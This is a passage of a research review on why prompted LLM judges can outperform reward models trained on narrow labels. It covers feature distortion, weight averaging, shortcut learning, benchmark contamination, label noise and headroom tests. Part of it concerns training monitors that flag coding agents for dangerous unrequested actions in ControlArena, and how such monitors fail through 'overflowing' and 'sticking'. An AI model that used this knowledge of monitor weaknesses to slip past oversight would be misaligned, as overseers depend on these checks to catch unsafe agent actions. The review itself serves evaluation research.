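The prediction about base models is hard to test, because a base model may not treat a judging prompt as a request for a verdict. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) gave base models worked examples before asking them to judge, and gave instruction-tuned models none. It also checked the effect of adding examples for three instruction-tuned judges, and the rate at which each preferred its own response to another model's changed by at most 4 points. Individual verdicts may have changed more than these rates, but the instruction-tuned models evidently didn't need examples to understand the task. A zero-shot comparison of base and instruction-tuned models would therefore mix the ability to judge with the ability to understand the request.

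*The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) treats a direct comparison of scores between a base model and its instruction-tuned version as unfair, because the base model sees a few examples of a task while the tuned version may have trained on large amounts of similar data. Here, that difference is the suspected cause of the judge's lead, so an experimenter would want to measure it rather than remove it.

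*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* reports the opposite pattern on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Without worked examples in the prompt, the instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA3-70B and Kimi-K2 did worse than their base versions, by 32.7% and 31.2%. If judging followed the same pattern, the prediction would fail. But the paper sampled answers differently from each kind of model and, as on MedCalc, the models were solving problems rather than judging answers.

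The evidence about the breadth of post-training is indirect. MOOD's prompted model, which had no safety training, did poorly, as predicted, but the benchmark has no matching run with a safety-trained version. In the Latxa results, fine-tuning lowered the correlation with human scores only for the larger judge, so size may affect the judge's lead as much as the breadth of its post-training does.

None of these studies measures how the judge's lead changes with post-training alone. An experimenter could measure this with one base model and several versions of it, each with broader post-training than the last. They would prompt each model as a judge and also train a copy of it as a reward model, using the same source labels for every copy. The base model would need a few worked examples in its prompt, and the other models should get the same ones.

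### How narrow training can distort features

After fine-tuning, the 70B Latxa judge in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* also agreed less with people on metacognition, which covers whether a response acknowledges uncertainty and missing information. Research on image models suggests how training on one kind of example could cause a decline like this on another kind.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only a model's final layer. Averaged over ten distribution shifts, fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on the source distribution (85% vs. 83%) but less accurate on the target distribution (59% vs. 66%).

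A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a pretrained model computes the feature x₁ + x₂, the correct output is always twice that feature, and x₂ is always 0 in the training data. A linear probe keeps the feature fixed and learns to multiply it by 2, which gives the right output for every input.

Fine-tuning changes the multiplier and the feature together. If the multiplier starts at 0 and training takes very small steps, the multiplier ends at about 1.25 and the feature's weight on x₁ rises from 1 to about 1.60. Since 1.25 × 1.60 = 2, the model fits every training example. The weight on x₂ stays at 1 because the training examples produce no gradient for it. For an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the model therefore outputs 1.25 instead of 2.

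Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. They prove a version of it for simple linear networks and show that stopping training early doesn't fix it. Starting from a good final layer helps. In the example, a multiplier that starts at 2 leaves no training error, so training doesn't change the other weights. In their experiments, training the final layer first and then the whole model gave target accuracy about 10 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning. The problem appeared when the pretrained features were good and the shift was large. With weaker features or very similar datasets, fine-tuning could do better than probing.

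The GENIES reward models also started with a random final layer, but their results only partly fit this account. Mass Mean Shift, which does not change the model's weights, did not outperform LoRA on the extreme shifts, where distortion should have been most harmful because the source and target differ so much. LoRA also changes weights in a more restricted way than the full fine-tuning that Kumar and colleagues analysed.

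### Mixing the old weights with the new

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, ran a comparison closer to that between a prompted judge and a trained one. They used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, which can classify a photograph with no further training by picking the caption that fits best. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, then averaged its weights before and after:

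θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Here θ₀ is the original weights, θ₁ is the fine-tuned weights, and α is the proportion taken from θ₁. The table shows accuracy (%) on ImageNet and average accuracy on five shifted versions of it, which include sketches and unusual photographs.

| Model | ImageNet | Five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.2 | 73.3 |
| Final layer trained | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| Fully fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 |
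| Average of zero-shot and fully fine-tuned weights (α = 0.5) | 86.8 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning gained 10 points on the source and lost nearly 5 under shift. It started from CLIP's own zero-shot classifier, so a randomly initialized final layer can't be the only cause of such losses. The averaged model kept the gain on the source and beat the zero-shot model under shift by 3.6 points. This supports the prediction that the original ability survives when the weights stay close to their starting values. It also counts against the idea that the new labels add little, because the model learned something from them that helped on the shifted images, though this benefit didn't show in the fully fine-tuned model.

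Source accuracy was a poor indicator of the damage. Models trained with two different learning rates differed in accuracy by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by up to 8 points under shift.

Wortsman and colleagues tested only image classification. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied the same averaging to language models fine-tuned on reasoning and reported better results on math problems when a model could make several attempts. It did not test judges under a distribution shift.

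An adapter does not automatically keep a model close to its original behaviour just because it adds few weights. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models*, found that methods of this kind fall well behind ones designed for robustness when image-text models face a shift. They also show that shrinking an adapter has the same effect as averaging weights. For an original matrix W and an adapter that adds Δ,

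W + αΔ = (1 − α)W + α(W + Δ)

An overseer could therefore test the prediction on a language model without training it twice. The model needs to give sensible verdicts at α = 0, so the overseer would train the adapter with the instruction-tuned judge's own Yes/No score as the output, instead of adding a new random layer. They would then measure target accuracy at several values of α, the adapter's strength. A steady fall in accuracy as α rises would suggest that narrow training damages the judge. If accuracy peaked at an intermediate value, that would mean the labels added useful information. The overseer should choose the α for the main result beforehand, and Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the target.

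Keeping a model close to its original weights also preserves unwanted biases. Christian and colleagues examined reward models trained with a penalty that protects the original model's ability to generate text. The gap between the Llama and Gemma versions was still large after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs, though the training data also differed from the data in their own experiments.

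### Training that selects among existing behaviours

Training can also lower accuracy without damaging any ability, by making the model use a different behaviour it already has. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built models that fail this way.

The researchers began with Gemma 3 1B Instruct and 375 multiple-choice science questions, each tagged "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". They trained the model to imitate two characters, Alice, who answers correctly under tag A and refuses under tag B, and Bob, who does the reverse. Each reply started with the character's name, so they could see which behaviour was active. After this stage, the model replied as each character about half the time.

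They then used reinforcement learning on 480 prompts, all with tag A, and rewarded only correct answers. The model learned to reply as Alice almost every time. Accuracy under tag A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.651, while accuracy under tag B fell from 0.40 to 0. The questions under the two tags were identical, so the model still had the knowledge to answer them. Training on tag B instead produced the opposite result.

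A simple calculation shows how this happens. Suppose the model follows behaviour i with probability wᵢ, and that behaviour earns an average reward rᵢ in training. The probabilities come from adjustable scores ηᵢ through a softmax, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Gradient ascent then changes each score at the rate

wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward over all behaviours. If Alice and Bob each have a probability of 0.5 and earn 0.6 and 0 under tag A, the average reward is 0.3. Alice's score then rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. How either would do under tag B never enters the calculation.

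Barzdukas and colleagues prove that when two behaviours earn the same top reward, the one that starts with the higher probability extends its lead during training. This might help explain the failures on wrong_arc, where the source labels were consistent with both following the instruction and picking the factually correct answer. If a model already tended to choose by factual correctness, training could have strengthened that tendency.

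The effect also appeared in three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters. It appeared again when the researchers replaced the tags with two different question sets. With six tags and twenty behaviours, training on three of the tags raised accuracy on those three to about 60% and lowered it to 0% on the other three.

In every case, though, the researchers had put the competing behaviours into the model themselves, and they used reinforcement learning on answers rather than preference labels. The result, which they describe as an existence proof, shows that accuracy can fall under a shift without the model losing ability, but it doesn't show that ordinary judges contain behaviours that compete in this way.

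### Whether the judge has already seen the task

Alternatively, the judge may do well on a target because its developer trained it on similar tasks or on the test itself. This would still be an effect of earlier training, but it would be a problem for the overseer. The training data can't have included reliable grades for research proposals that nobody can grade reliably, so the judge's lead on the stand-in might not carry over to them.

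Exposure to benchmark data can change scores a great deal. *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) reports that adding benchmark training sets to the training data roughly doubled the Chinese-language scores of models that had seen very little Chinese. One score rose from 24.18 to 48.62. When the researchers also included test data, models with 1.3 billion parameters beat ones with 65 billion on most tasks.

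Overlap remains a problem with recent models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a music-harmony task on which Kimi-K3.1-Pro, when asked to list its instructions, gave four vocal ranges that a hidden test checks but the instructions don't mention. It also reports benchmark test sets in the training data of base models. A base model may have seen the target too, so comparing base and instruction-tuned judges isn't enough to rule out overlap.

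If the judge and the reward model start from the same weights, both saw the same data in earlier training. Overlap between that data and the test data then favours the judge only if prompting draws on what the model learned from it, and source training suppresses that knowledge or fails to use it. Overlap is more likely to favour the judge when the judge is a newer or larger model than the one the overseer trained.

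*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) discusses a remedy called train-before-test, which gives every model the same training on a task before comparing them. To apply this to a judge, an experimenter could train its base and instruction-tuned versions on the same labelled target examples. If the instruction-tuned version's advantage disappeared, familiarity with the task probably explained much of it. But the choice of training data can change the result, especially on reasoning tasks, and even an official training set may not match its test. For example, MMLU tests knowledge in many fields, but its training set focuses on reading comprehension.

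Another test is to rewrite each instruction so that the better response becomes the worse one, then check whether the judge changes its verdict. Remembered answers would no longer help. If the verdict stays the same, the cause would need further investigation, because some models ignore a changed prompt for reasons other than memorization. The rewritten tasks should also be about as hard as the originals. Kimi-K2's accuracy fell from 94.20% on a standard math test to 76.34% on an altered version, but the altered version was also harder, so the drop can't be attributed to memorization alone.

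Tasks written after the judge's release avoid exact overlap with its training data, but the judge may still have trained on similar tasks. The experimenter should therefore include kinds of task that are rare in post-training data and see whether the judge's lead over the reward model shrinks on them.

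## Testing whether narrow or weak training data is to blame

The second explanation for the judge's lead is that several rules fit the source labels, and the reward model learns one that fails on the target. Suppose that in all 650 of the overseer's labelled pairs, the better grocery list is also the shorter one. A reward model can fit every label by giving higher scores either to lists that follow the instruction or to shorter lists. If it learns to score shorter lists higher, it will still do well on new pairs of the same kind but fail on research proposals whenever the better proposal is longer. The zero-shot judge never trains on those pairs, so it can't learn the wrong rule from them.

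Three faults in the source data could cause this, and each has its own remedy.

| Fault | Example | Change to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | The better list is always shorter | Add pairs in which the better list is longer |
| Wrong labels | Reviewers choose the list that only sounds healthier | Have more reliable reviewers relabel the same pairs |
| Too little variety | Every pair is about groceries | Replace some pairs with other kinds of task |

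To test for a fault in the training data, the experimenter corrects it and keeps the model, the training method and the number of pairs the same. If accuracy on the target distribution rises to the judge's level or above, the fault was large enough to account for the judge's lead. A smaller rise means it accounts for only part of the lead. Neither result rules out that training damaged the model's earlier abilities, because the feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues describe also depends on what the training examples leave out.

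### Adding a few target examples

Clymer and colleagues ran this kind of test on LLaMA-30B with LoRA. They replaced 1%, 5%, 10% or 35% of the source examples with target examples and trained as before. At 1%, only 6 of the 650 examples came from the target.

Those six examples completely changed how the model generalized on most shifts, including the shift to sycophancy_mimicry, where LoRA had done worse than chance. They probably did this by contradicting a rule that fit the other 644 examples as well as the intended one, since six examples are probably too few to teach a model much about flattery.

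The length shortcut was much harder to remove. In alpaca_short → alpaca_long, the model still generalized badly when 10% of its training examples came from alpaca_long, where the longer response is better. (The paper also names alpaca_long once among the targets that changed easily, which contradicts its own more detailed account.)

A short calculation shows why a few counterexamples may not be enough. If 5% of the training pairs contradict the length rule, a reward model that uses only length does best by giving the shorter response a probability of 95% every time. Its average loss is then

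−0.95 ln(0.95) − 0.05 ln(0.05) ≈ 0.20

compared with 0.69 for random guessing. Length alone therefore removes about 71% of the loss. In the actual run with 5% target examples, the loss fell almost to zero, so the model must have learned something more about the 30 or so contrary pairs. Clymer and colleagues suspect that it memorized them before it gave up the length rule. If so, the model had little reason left to learn a better rule, because it already fitted every label.

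An overseer who suspects a shortcut should therefore balance the training pairs rather than add a few exceptions. If the better list is shorter in half the pairs and longer in the other half, a rule based on length does no better than guessing.

Target examples both add variety and contradict shortcuts, so this experiment doesn't show which made the difference. The overseer also can't repeat the experiment exactly without reliable labels for the research proposals, but can write new source pairs that break a suspected shortcut, such as pairs of grocery lists in which the longer one is better. This only works for shortcuts that someone has thought of. Xu and Gao removed their shortcut only from the test logs. Removing it from the training logs as well would test this remedy.

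### Features that are more salient than truth

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) altered datasets to see which methods would fail. They used the base versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The methods had to judge whether claims were true without any correct labels from the target task.

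| Method | Labels used | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | None | Compares the model's probabilities for a positive and a negative answer |
| Bootstrapped prompt | The model's own | Puts examples with the model's guesses in the prompt, has it label more, and repeats |
| CCS and PCA probes | None | Look for a direction that separates a claim marked true from the same claim marked false |
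| Easy-to-hard probe | Number comparisons | Trains on simple labelled statements and applies the result to the target |
| Combined probe | Number comparisons | Trains on the easy labels and the CCS objective together |
| Ensembles | None or number comparisons | Add up the scores of 128 or 256 probes |

The zero-shot prompt works like a prompted judge's Yes/No score, but these models had no instruction tuning. The easy-to-hard probe is the closest match to a reward model trained on a source.

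The first change added a distracting feature. Each item had one correct and one incorrect solution to a school math problem from GSM8K, and Canavan and colleagues added the feature to one of them at random. In one version, the prompt mentioned that a professor had given the same answer as the chosen solution. In the others, the chosen solution had extra punctuation or used the past or future tense. The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points with the punctuation and less than 2 with the tense.

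None of these features were related to the right answer, so using them couldn't have improved a method's accuracy. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did the most harm because it stood out most in the model's internal representation.

The team found a similar pattern in real text. LIAR is a collection of political statements labeled separately for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, every method except the ensembles of PCA probes gave answers that matched the political labels better than the factual ones. In a test on news-site comments, the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit. Every method designed to work without target labels, except the bootstrapped prompt, gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

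Salient features also distracted the prompting methods, which limits how much the training data can explain. If a zero-shot prompt and a trained probe both follow the professor, the probe's source data can't be the only cause. Better source data might still help the probe ignore the professor, but the distraction would not explain why the judge did better than the probe.

### Unbalanced data and questions without answers

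The second change made the training set lopsided, which matters for an overseer because real collections often contain very few failures. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands from an AI agent. Some sequences downloaded and ran malware. In the training set, 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe.

When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75 AUROC. It was trained only on number comparisons, so the imbalance didn't affect it, and it reached 0.87 on the 70B model. The zero-shot prompt doesn't use the training set either, so this result puts it at least 0.12 behind the probe. Labels from an easy and seemingly unrelated task can therefore beat a zero-shot prompt on a much harder one. On the 8B model, however, the probe reached only 0.67.

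Two details make the 70B result less certain. The prompt for this task used the chat format of instruction-tuned Llama models, which could have put a base model at a disadvantage. The data also contained a possible shortcut, because a weaker model had written at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences but no steps in the malicious ones. The easy-to-hard probe could not have learned this difference from its labels, but probes trained on the command sequences might have.

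An imbalance between correct and wrong solutions in the training set did less damage on the math problems than the team expected. CCS and PCA probes first take all claims marked true and subtract the group's average activations from each one, then do the same for all claims marked false. If every training solution is wrong, the first group contains only false statements and the second only true ones. Subtracting the averages should then remove the difference between truth and falsehood along with the difference between the two words used to mark the claims. But probes trained only on wrong solutions did as well as those trained on a balanced set, or better. Probes trained only on correct solutions did significantly worse.

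The third change mixed the math solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the solutions and middling scores to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured this as

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μG − μP)²]

where G is the set of scores for the math solutions, P is the set for the political opinions, Var is the variance and μ the average. Suppose the two averages are equal and the math scores have a variance of 4. If the political scores also have a variance of 4, the result is 50%. If their variance is only 0.5, it is 89%. Some methods ranked the math solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but every method that worked without target labels stayed below 60% on this measure. They were therefore about as confident on opinions as on arithmetic. An overseer who trusted the most confident verdicts on research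 proposals could make the same mistake with questions that nobody can yet answer.

Ensembles and combined probes sometimes did better than the other methods, but not reliably. The comparison also favours the unsupervised probes in one respect, because Canavan and colleagues decided which end of a probe's direction means "true" by choosing the one that gave the higher AUROC. A probe that was wrong most of the time would therefore count as right most of the time. They based this step on the original work on CCS. Clymer and colleagues used the code from that work, so a similar step might explain why CCS never fell below random guessing in GENIES.

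Canavan and colleagues did not test any fine-tuned models. Their results show that these data problems can make probes and prompts fail, but a reward model trained with LoRA might respond differently.

### Easy labels in place of unreliable ones

An overseer who can't trust labels for hard questions could train on easy ones instead. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* gives a hopeful account of this approach. The researchers trained models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones, then measured

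gap recovered = (S − Z) / (T − Z)

Let Z be zero-shot accuracy on hard questions, S accuracy on them after training on easy questions, and T accuracy on them after training on hard questions. Training on easy questions recovers (S − Z)/(T − Z) of the gap between Z and T, while differential elicitation is (S − Z)/T. With invented accuracies of Z = 0.60, S = 0.675 and T = 0.70, training on easy questions recovers 75% of the gap, but differential elicitation is only about 0.11. A high percentage can therefore correspond to a small gain when the gap is small.

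The main tests used the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 on science, math and general-knowledge questions. Easy science questions came from grades 3 to 5 and hard ones from grade 8. Easy math problems took two or three steps and hard ones took six to eleven. The researchers tried seven measures of difficulty and trained the model with examples in the prompt, a linear probe or LoRA. Easy data usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. The researchers propose that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, regardless of how hard the question is.

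Training on easy data could even work better than training on hard data when the hard labels contained more errors, or when the same budget bought more easy examples. An overseer who can't label hard tasks reliably therefore has reason to label easy ones accurately instead.

This result is limited evidence about judges. The models were answering questions rather than comparing two responses, and the easy and hard questions came from the same datasets, so the shift was mainly in difficulty. The zero-shot baseline was a base model, which training may improve just by teaching it the answer format. The researchers also found signs that performance may begin to fall when the gap in difficulty is large enough, and the gap between grocery lists and research proposals would be very large.

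### Separating wrong labels from the shift

Wrong source labels may be only part of the reason a reward model fails on a target. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much wrong labels contribute. They trained a small reward model on half of a preference dataset with its original labels. The small model then labelled the other half with probabilities, such as 80% for response A, and they trained a larger model on those labels.

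Le and colleagues did this with a 1-billion-parameter and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and two Qwen models of similar sizes, training all four with LoRA. Three of the datasets concerned helpfulness and three harmlessness, and the team tested each reward model on the other two datasets in its category. The larger Llama model's accuracy on a dataset called Anthropic Helpful shows how the measurement works.

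| Training data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful, original labels | 72.6 |
| HelpSteer3, original labels | 61.0 |
| HelpSteer3, labels from the small model | 54.4 |

Training on a different dataset lowered the score by about 11.7 points, the difference between the first two rows. Weaker labels lowered it by about 6.6 points, the difference between the last two. Averaged over all 24 combinations of source, target and model family, the shift lowered scores by 5.22 points and the weaker labels by another 1.15, so weaker labels accounted for about 18% of the total loss. In 9 of the 24 combinations, the model trained on weaker labels did slightly better than the one trained on the original labels.

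The average covers two categories with very different results. The shift lowered accuracy by about 8.4 points on the helpfulness datasets but only 2.0 on the harmlessness ones, while the weaker labels lowered it by 1.3 and 1.0 points (calculated from the team's accuracy results). The shift's effect on harmlessness is small partly because of an odd result on PKU-SafeRLHF. The larger Llama model scored 89.3% there after training on that dataset but 96.5% after training on another, so training on the target didn't give the best achievable accuracy.

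These labels were also not very bad. On the source datasets, the small model that supplied them was at most 5.3 points less accurate than the larger model trained on the original labels. The overseer's problem could be much worse if reviewers all miss the same hidden flaw in a research proposal. The study shows that moderate label errors were a minor part of the loss, but not how much shared human errors would add to it.

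### Holding the model near its starting point

Le and colleagues also tested a way to limit the damage, which they call representation anchoring. During training, they keep a frozen copy of the original model and penalize the trained model for moving away from it. The loss for each pair is

L = L(labels) + λD

where L(labels) is the usual loss and D measures how far the two models' activations differ. To calculate D, they take the activations in the final layer for every token of a response, average the squared differences between the trained model and the frozen copy, and add the results for the two responses. The setting λ controls the strength of the penalty.

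With anchoring, the weaker labels lowered accuracy by an average of 0.23 points instead of 1.15. In the example above, accuracy on Anthropic Helpful rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, about the same as with the original labels. The shift still lowered accuracy much more than the weaker labels did. Le and colleagues don't report a model trained with both anchoring and the original labels, so it isn't clear whether anchoring would also reduce the drop caused by the shift.

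Letting the activations change moderately worked best. The team set λ to 0.0001 in the main tests; a value of 0.01 kept the activations closer to the original but usually lowered accuracy on both source and target. To check what the models had retained, the team froze several of them after training on HelpSteer3 and fitted a new linear probe to each, using the original HelpSteer3 labels. On Anthropic Helpful, the probe was 60.0% accurate with the anchored model and 55.1% with the ordinary one. Anchoring had preserved some information about preferences that ordinary training had made harder for a linear probe to recover.

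Averaging old and new weights worked well for image models but did poorly here. With a quarter of the LoRA update applied, the Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 was about 52% accurate on that dataset, close to chance. The cause was probably the untrained scoring layer. Starting from a judge's Yes/No score would avoid using an untrained layer.

Anchoring also failed on some shifts. The larger Qwen model, trained on HelpSteer3 with anchoring, scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, while the small Qwen model that had supplied its labels scored 59.4%. Better labels would not have solved this problem, since the larger model reached only 58.4% even when trained on the original labels. The two datasets differ in many ways. For example, preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Le and colleagues don't separate the effects of length, writing style and annotators'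 differing standards.

They also didn't test a zero-shot judge. They report gains over the small model, but *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* warns that this can be a weak baseline, because a larger model can greatly outperform a smaller trained one without any training. The larger models were already instruction-tuned, so they could easily have been prompted as judges. Anchoring reduced the harm from weak labels, but without this comparison we can't tell whether it produced a better judge than the original model.

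### Training on a neighbouring task

In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) compared trained models with prompted versions of the same models. Their results are the strongest case for training among these studies. They used LoRA to train instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, with 8 billion to 235 billion parameters, to answer a classification question with a single token, 1 or 0. The score was the probability of 1 divided by the combined probability of 1 and 0.

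The source was a set of about 50,000 artificial conversations, labelled by whether the user wanted help with a cyberattack. The target came from ControlArena, a collection of environments for testing AI agents, where the monitor had to decide whether a coding agent had done something dangerous that nobody had requested. The two tasks differed in the question, the kind of text and whether the user or the agent was under suspicion. Even so, training on the cyber conversations achieved 75% of the AUROC improvement from training on ControlArena itself.

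Labels from another task were useful only if that task was close enough to the target. Training on cyber harm helped more on ControlArena than training on chemical harm or movie reviews. When Martin and Roger already had some ControlArena data, adding cyber data still helped, even when there was 14 times as much cyber data as ControlArena data. An overseer with a few reliable labels for the target could therefore add many from a related task.

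The gains carried over to other prompts and output formats. Rewording the prompt or asking for "yes" and "no" instead of 1 and 0 made no difference. Training on single-token cyber labels also raised the 8B model's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.94 when it could reason before answering.

Even imperfect labels could be useful. In another experiment, Martin and Roger had the judge label a dataset after reasoning about each item, trained it to give the same verdicts in one token, and repeated this five times. The judge improved with each round and approached the accuracy of a model trained on correct labels, despite the mistakes in its own verdicts.

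The 75% figure is probably somewhat optimistic. Martin and Roger chose the learning rate that worked best on the ControlArena test set when training on ControlArena data, which gave the trained models some information about the target that the prompted model didn't have. The comparison model also trained on two ControlArena environments and was tested on two others, so its accuracy may underestimate what training on the exact target could achieve. If so, the cyber data recovered a smaller share of the true gap.

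A model trained on movie reviews, which Martin and Roger included as an unrelated task, did surprisingly well at spotting hidden math work in answers to biology questions. They attribute this partly to the original model's very poor calibration on that dataset. Some of the gain from training may therefore come from practice at giving a usable score rather than from learning what harm looks like.

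### When the trained monitor ignored the question

The same training also made the models worse than their zero-shot versions in some situations. Martin and Roger describe two kinds of failure, and in both the model followed a rule from the training data instead of its prompt.

They call the first "overflowing". The training prompt asked only about cyberattacks, but the trained model also flagged chemical harm and misinformation when asked the same question. Every harmful conversation in its training data had involved cyber harm, so "harmful" and "cyber harm" fitted the labels equally well. This mistake produces false alarms for an overseer who needs an answer to a specific question, though one who wants to catch all kinds of harm might welcome it.

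They call the second "sticking". After training on harmful and harmless conversations, the model had to answer a new question about the same kind of conversation: whether the user was French. It kept answering yes when a conversation contained the kinds of harm it had seen in training, although it would have answered correctly before training. Training therefore left it less accurate on this question than a zero-shot judge. The model had seen these conversations with only one question during training, so it could fit every label without using the question.

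Ordinary tests of ability did not reveal the problem. After training on 42,000 cyber examples, the 8B model scored 0.856 on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, compared with 0.854 before. Its MMLU-Pro score barely changed either. The model could still follow instructions in general and ignored them only when the text closely resembled its training data. An overseer therefore needs to test for sticking directly, by asking the model a new question about familiar text.

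Further training on general instructions largely fixed both failures and reduced accuracy on the original task only slightly. This suggests that the original training data had too little variety, because the added examples required the model to read the prompt. Martin and Roger had the original Qwen model write the responses for these examples so that the extra training wouldn't also teach a new writing style.

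When Martin and Roger shuffled the classification examples together with general instructions, most of the benefit of the classification data disappeared because the instructions dominated the loss. Each classification example contributes one token to the loss, while the average response to an instruction contributes about 4,000. The 3,000 classification examples therefore contributed 3,000 tokens, and the 200,000 instructions contributed about 800 million. When they put all the classification training first, the benefit remained after the much longer instruction training at all three model sizes. Giving each classification example 125 times its normal weight also worked in a test on the 8B model.

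This remedy is harder to apply to a standard reward model. A monitor that answers a written question can learn from examples in which the question changes, but a reward model with a single numerical output always scores responses on the same implicit question, and only the instruction and the response vary. Its training pairs would have to include instructions that reverse which response is better, such as an instruction to answer correctly and another to answer incorrectly. The exam questions used to train the models that failed on wrong_arc included no such reversals.

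## Testing whether the model has anything left to elicit

A third possible reason a reward model fails to beat the zero-shot judge is that the judge already uses all the relevant knowledge and skills in the underlying model, so no method could do better. Suppose the judge assesses 70% of research proposals correctly, and the other 30% depend on facts or skills the model lacks. Neither cleaner source data nor a gentler training method would help with that 30%.

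Headroom, the gap between the zero-shot judge's accuracy and the accuracy reached by training on target data, indicates how much is left to elicit from the model. If the gap is small, the judge was probably close to the model's limit. If it is large, the model's limit can't explain why training on source data failed.

### Reading the three accuracies together

The table gives a possible interpretation of each pattern of zero-shot accuracy (Z), source-trained accuracy (S) and the target-trained ceiling (T). The example numbers are invented. Two accuracies count as equal if the confidence interval for their difference lies within a margin the overseer set beforehand.

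| Pattern | Example (Z, S, T) | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|
| All three equal | 0.90, 0.90, 0.91 | A limit: the judge already expresses what the model can do |
| S below Z; Z equal to T | 0.90, 0.75, 0.91 | A limit on what training could gain, plus damage to earlier abilities or a shortcut that made it lose |
| S equal to Z; both below T | 0.70, 0.70, 0.95 | Narrow or weak source data; no limit |
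| S below Z; Z below T | 0.70, 0.55, 0.95 | Damage to earlier abilities or a shortcut; no limit |
| S between Z and T | 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 | None: training helped but left some ability unused |
| S equal to T; both above Z | 0.70, 0.94, 0.95 | None: training worked |
| T below Z | 0.90, 0.75, 0.80 | None yet: the ceiling is too low to use |

Measuring headroom can't distinguish damage from a shortcut, because both lower S and leave Z and T unchanged. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to vary the adapter's strength or correct the source data and see what changes. Three equal accuracies near 50% are also harder to interpret than three near 90%, because the model may lack the ability or every method may have failed to elicit it.

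### Two GENIES tasks with large headroom

Two of the LoRA results that Clymer and colleagues report for LLaMA-30B show training failing where there was plenty to gain.

| Source → target | Z | S | T | Headroom | Differential elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| us_history → unhelpful_alpaca | 0.138 | 0.124 | 1.000 | 0.862 | −0.014 |
| raven_matrices → crt_1 | 0.368 | 0.132 | 1.000 | 0.632 | −0.236 |

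On unhelpful_alpaca, where the instructions apparently ask for unhelpful answers, S and Z are equal within noise and both are far below T. On crt_1, where the intuitive answers are wrong, training on Raven matrices lost 24 points when it could have gained 63. The model's limits can't explain either result, since the same model got every target pair right after training on the target.

The reward model trained on history questions chose the correct response out of two only 12.4% of the time on unhelpful_alpaca, so reversing all its verdicts would give 87.6%. Reversing the verdicts on crt_1 would give 86.8%. The model could therefore tell the two kinds of response in unhelpful_alpaca apart without having seen any target labels, but it ranked them the wrong way round. Target training probably had to change which response the model preferred more than it had to teach the model to distinguish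 them.

But Z in these rows is the accuracy of the likelihood baseline, not of a prompted judge. If an instruction-tuned judge scored 0.97 on unhelpful_alpaca, its headroom would be 0.03, and the result would move to the second row of the decision table, where the judge is near the limit. The two tasks show that LLaMA-30B could do far better than both the baseline and the reward model, but they don't show how much headroom a prompted judge would have.

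A ceiling of 1.000 may also overstate what an overseer can use. If every instruction in the target asks for an unhelpful answer, a model can reach 100% by ignoring the instruction and always preferring unhelpful answers. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that target-trained accuracy doesn't show whether a model has any general representation of following instructions. They suggest fine-tuning on a varied set of instructions instead of one narrow target, which would give a ceiling closer to what the overseer needs.

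### How the ceiling can mislead

The ceiling is too high if target training teaches the model something new. Clymer and colleagues suspect this happened on ranking_logic_hard, a set of logic puzzles. One puzzle gives eight clues about the densities of seven materials, such as "F is denser than G", and asks which material is second densest. After fine-tuning, even LLaMA-7B reached 99% accuracy. They consider this suspiciously good and think the puzzles are simple enough for a network to learn a special-purpose procedure. The headroom would then include a new skill that no prompt or source data could have elicited.

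They capped target training at 650 examples to limit this problem. The size of the cap matters. In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned base models on correct labels for two judging tasks, checking math solutions and ranking chat responses. Increasing the number of labels from about 2,000 to about 30,000 raised accuracy by around 10 points. They think the larger runs probably taught the models something new, so a ceiling based on 30,000 labels would overstate what the models could do before training.

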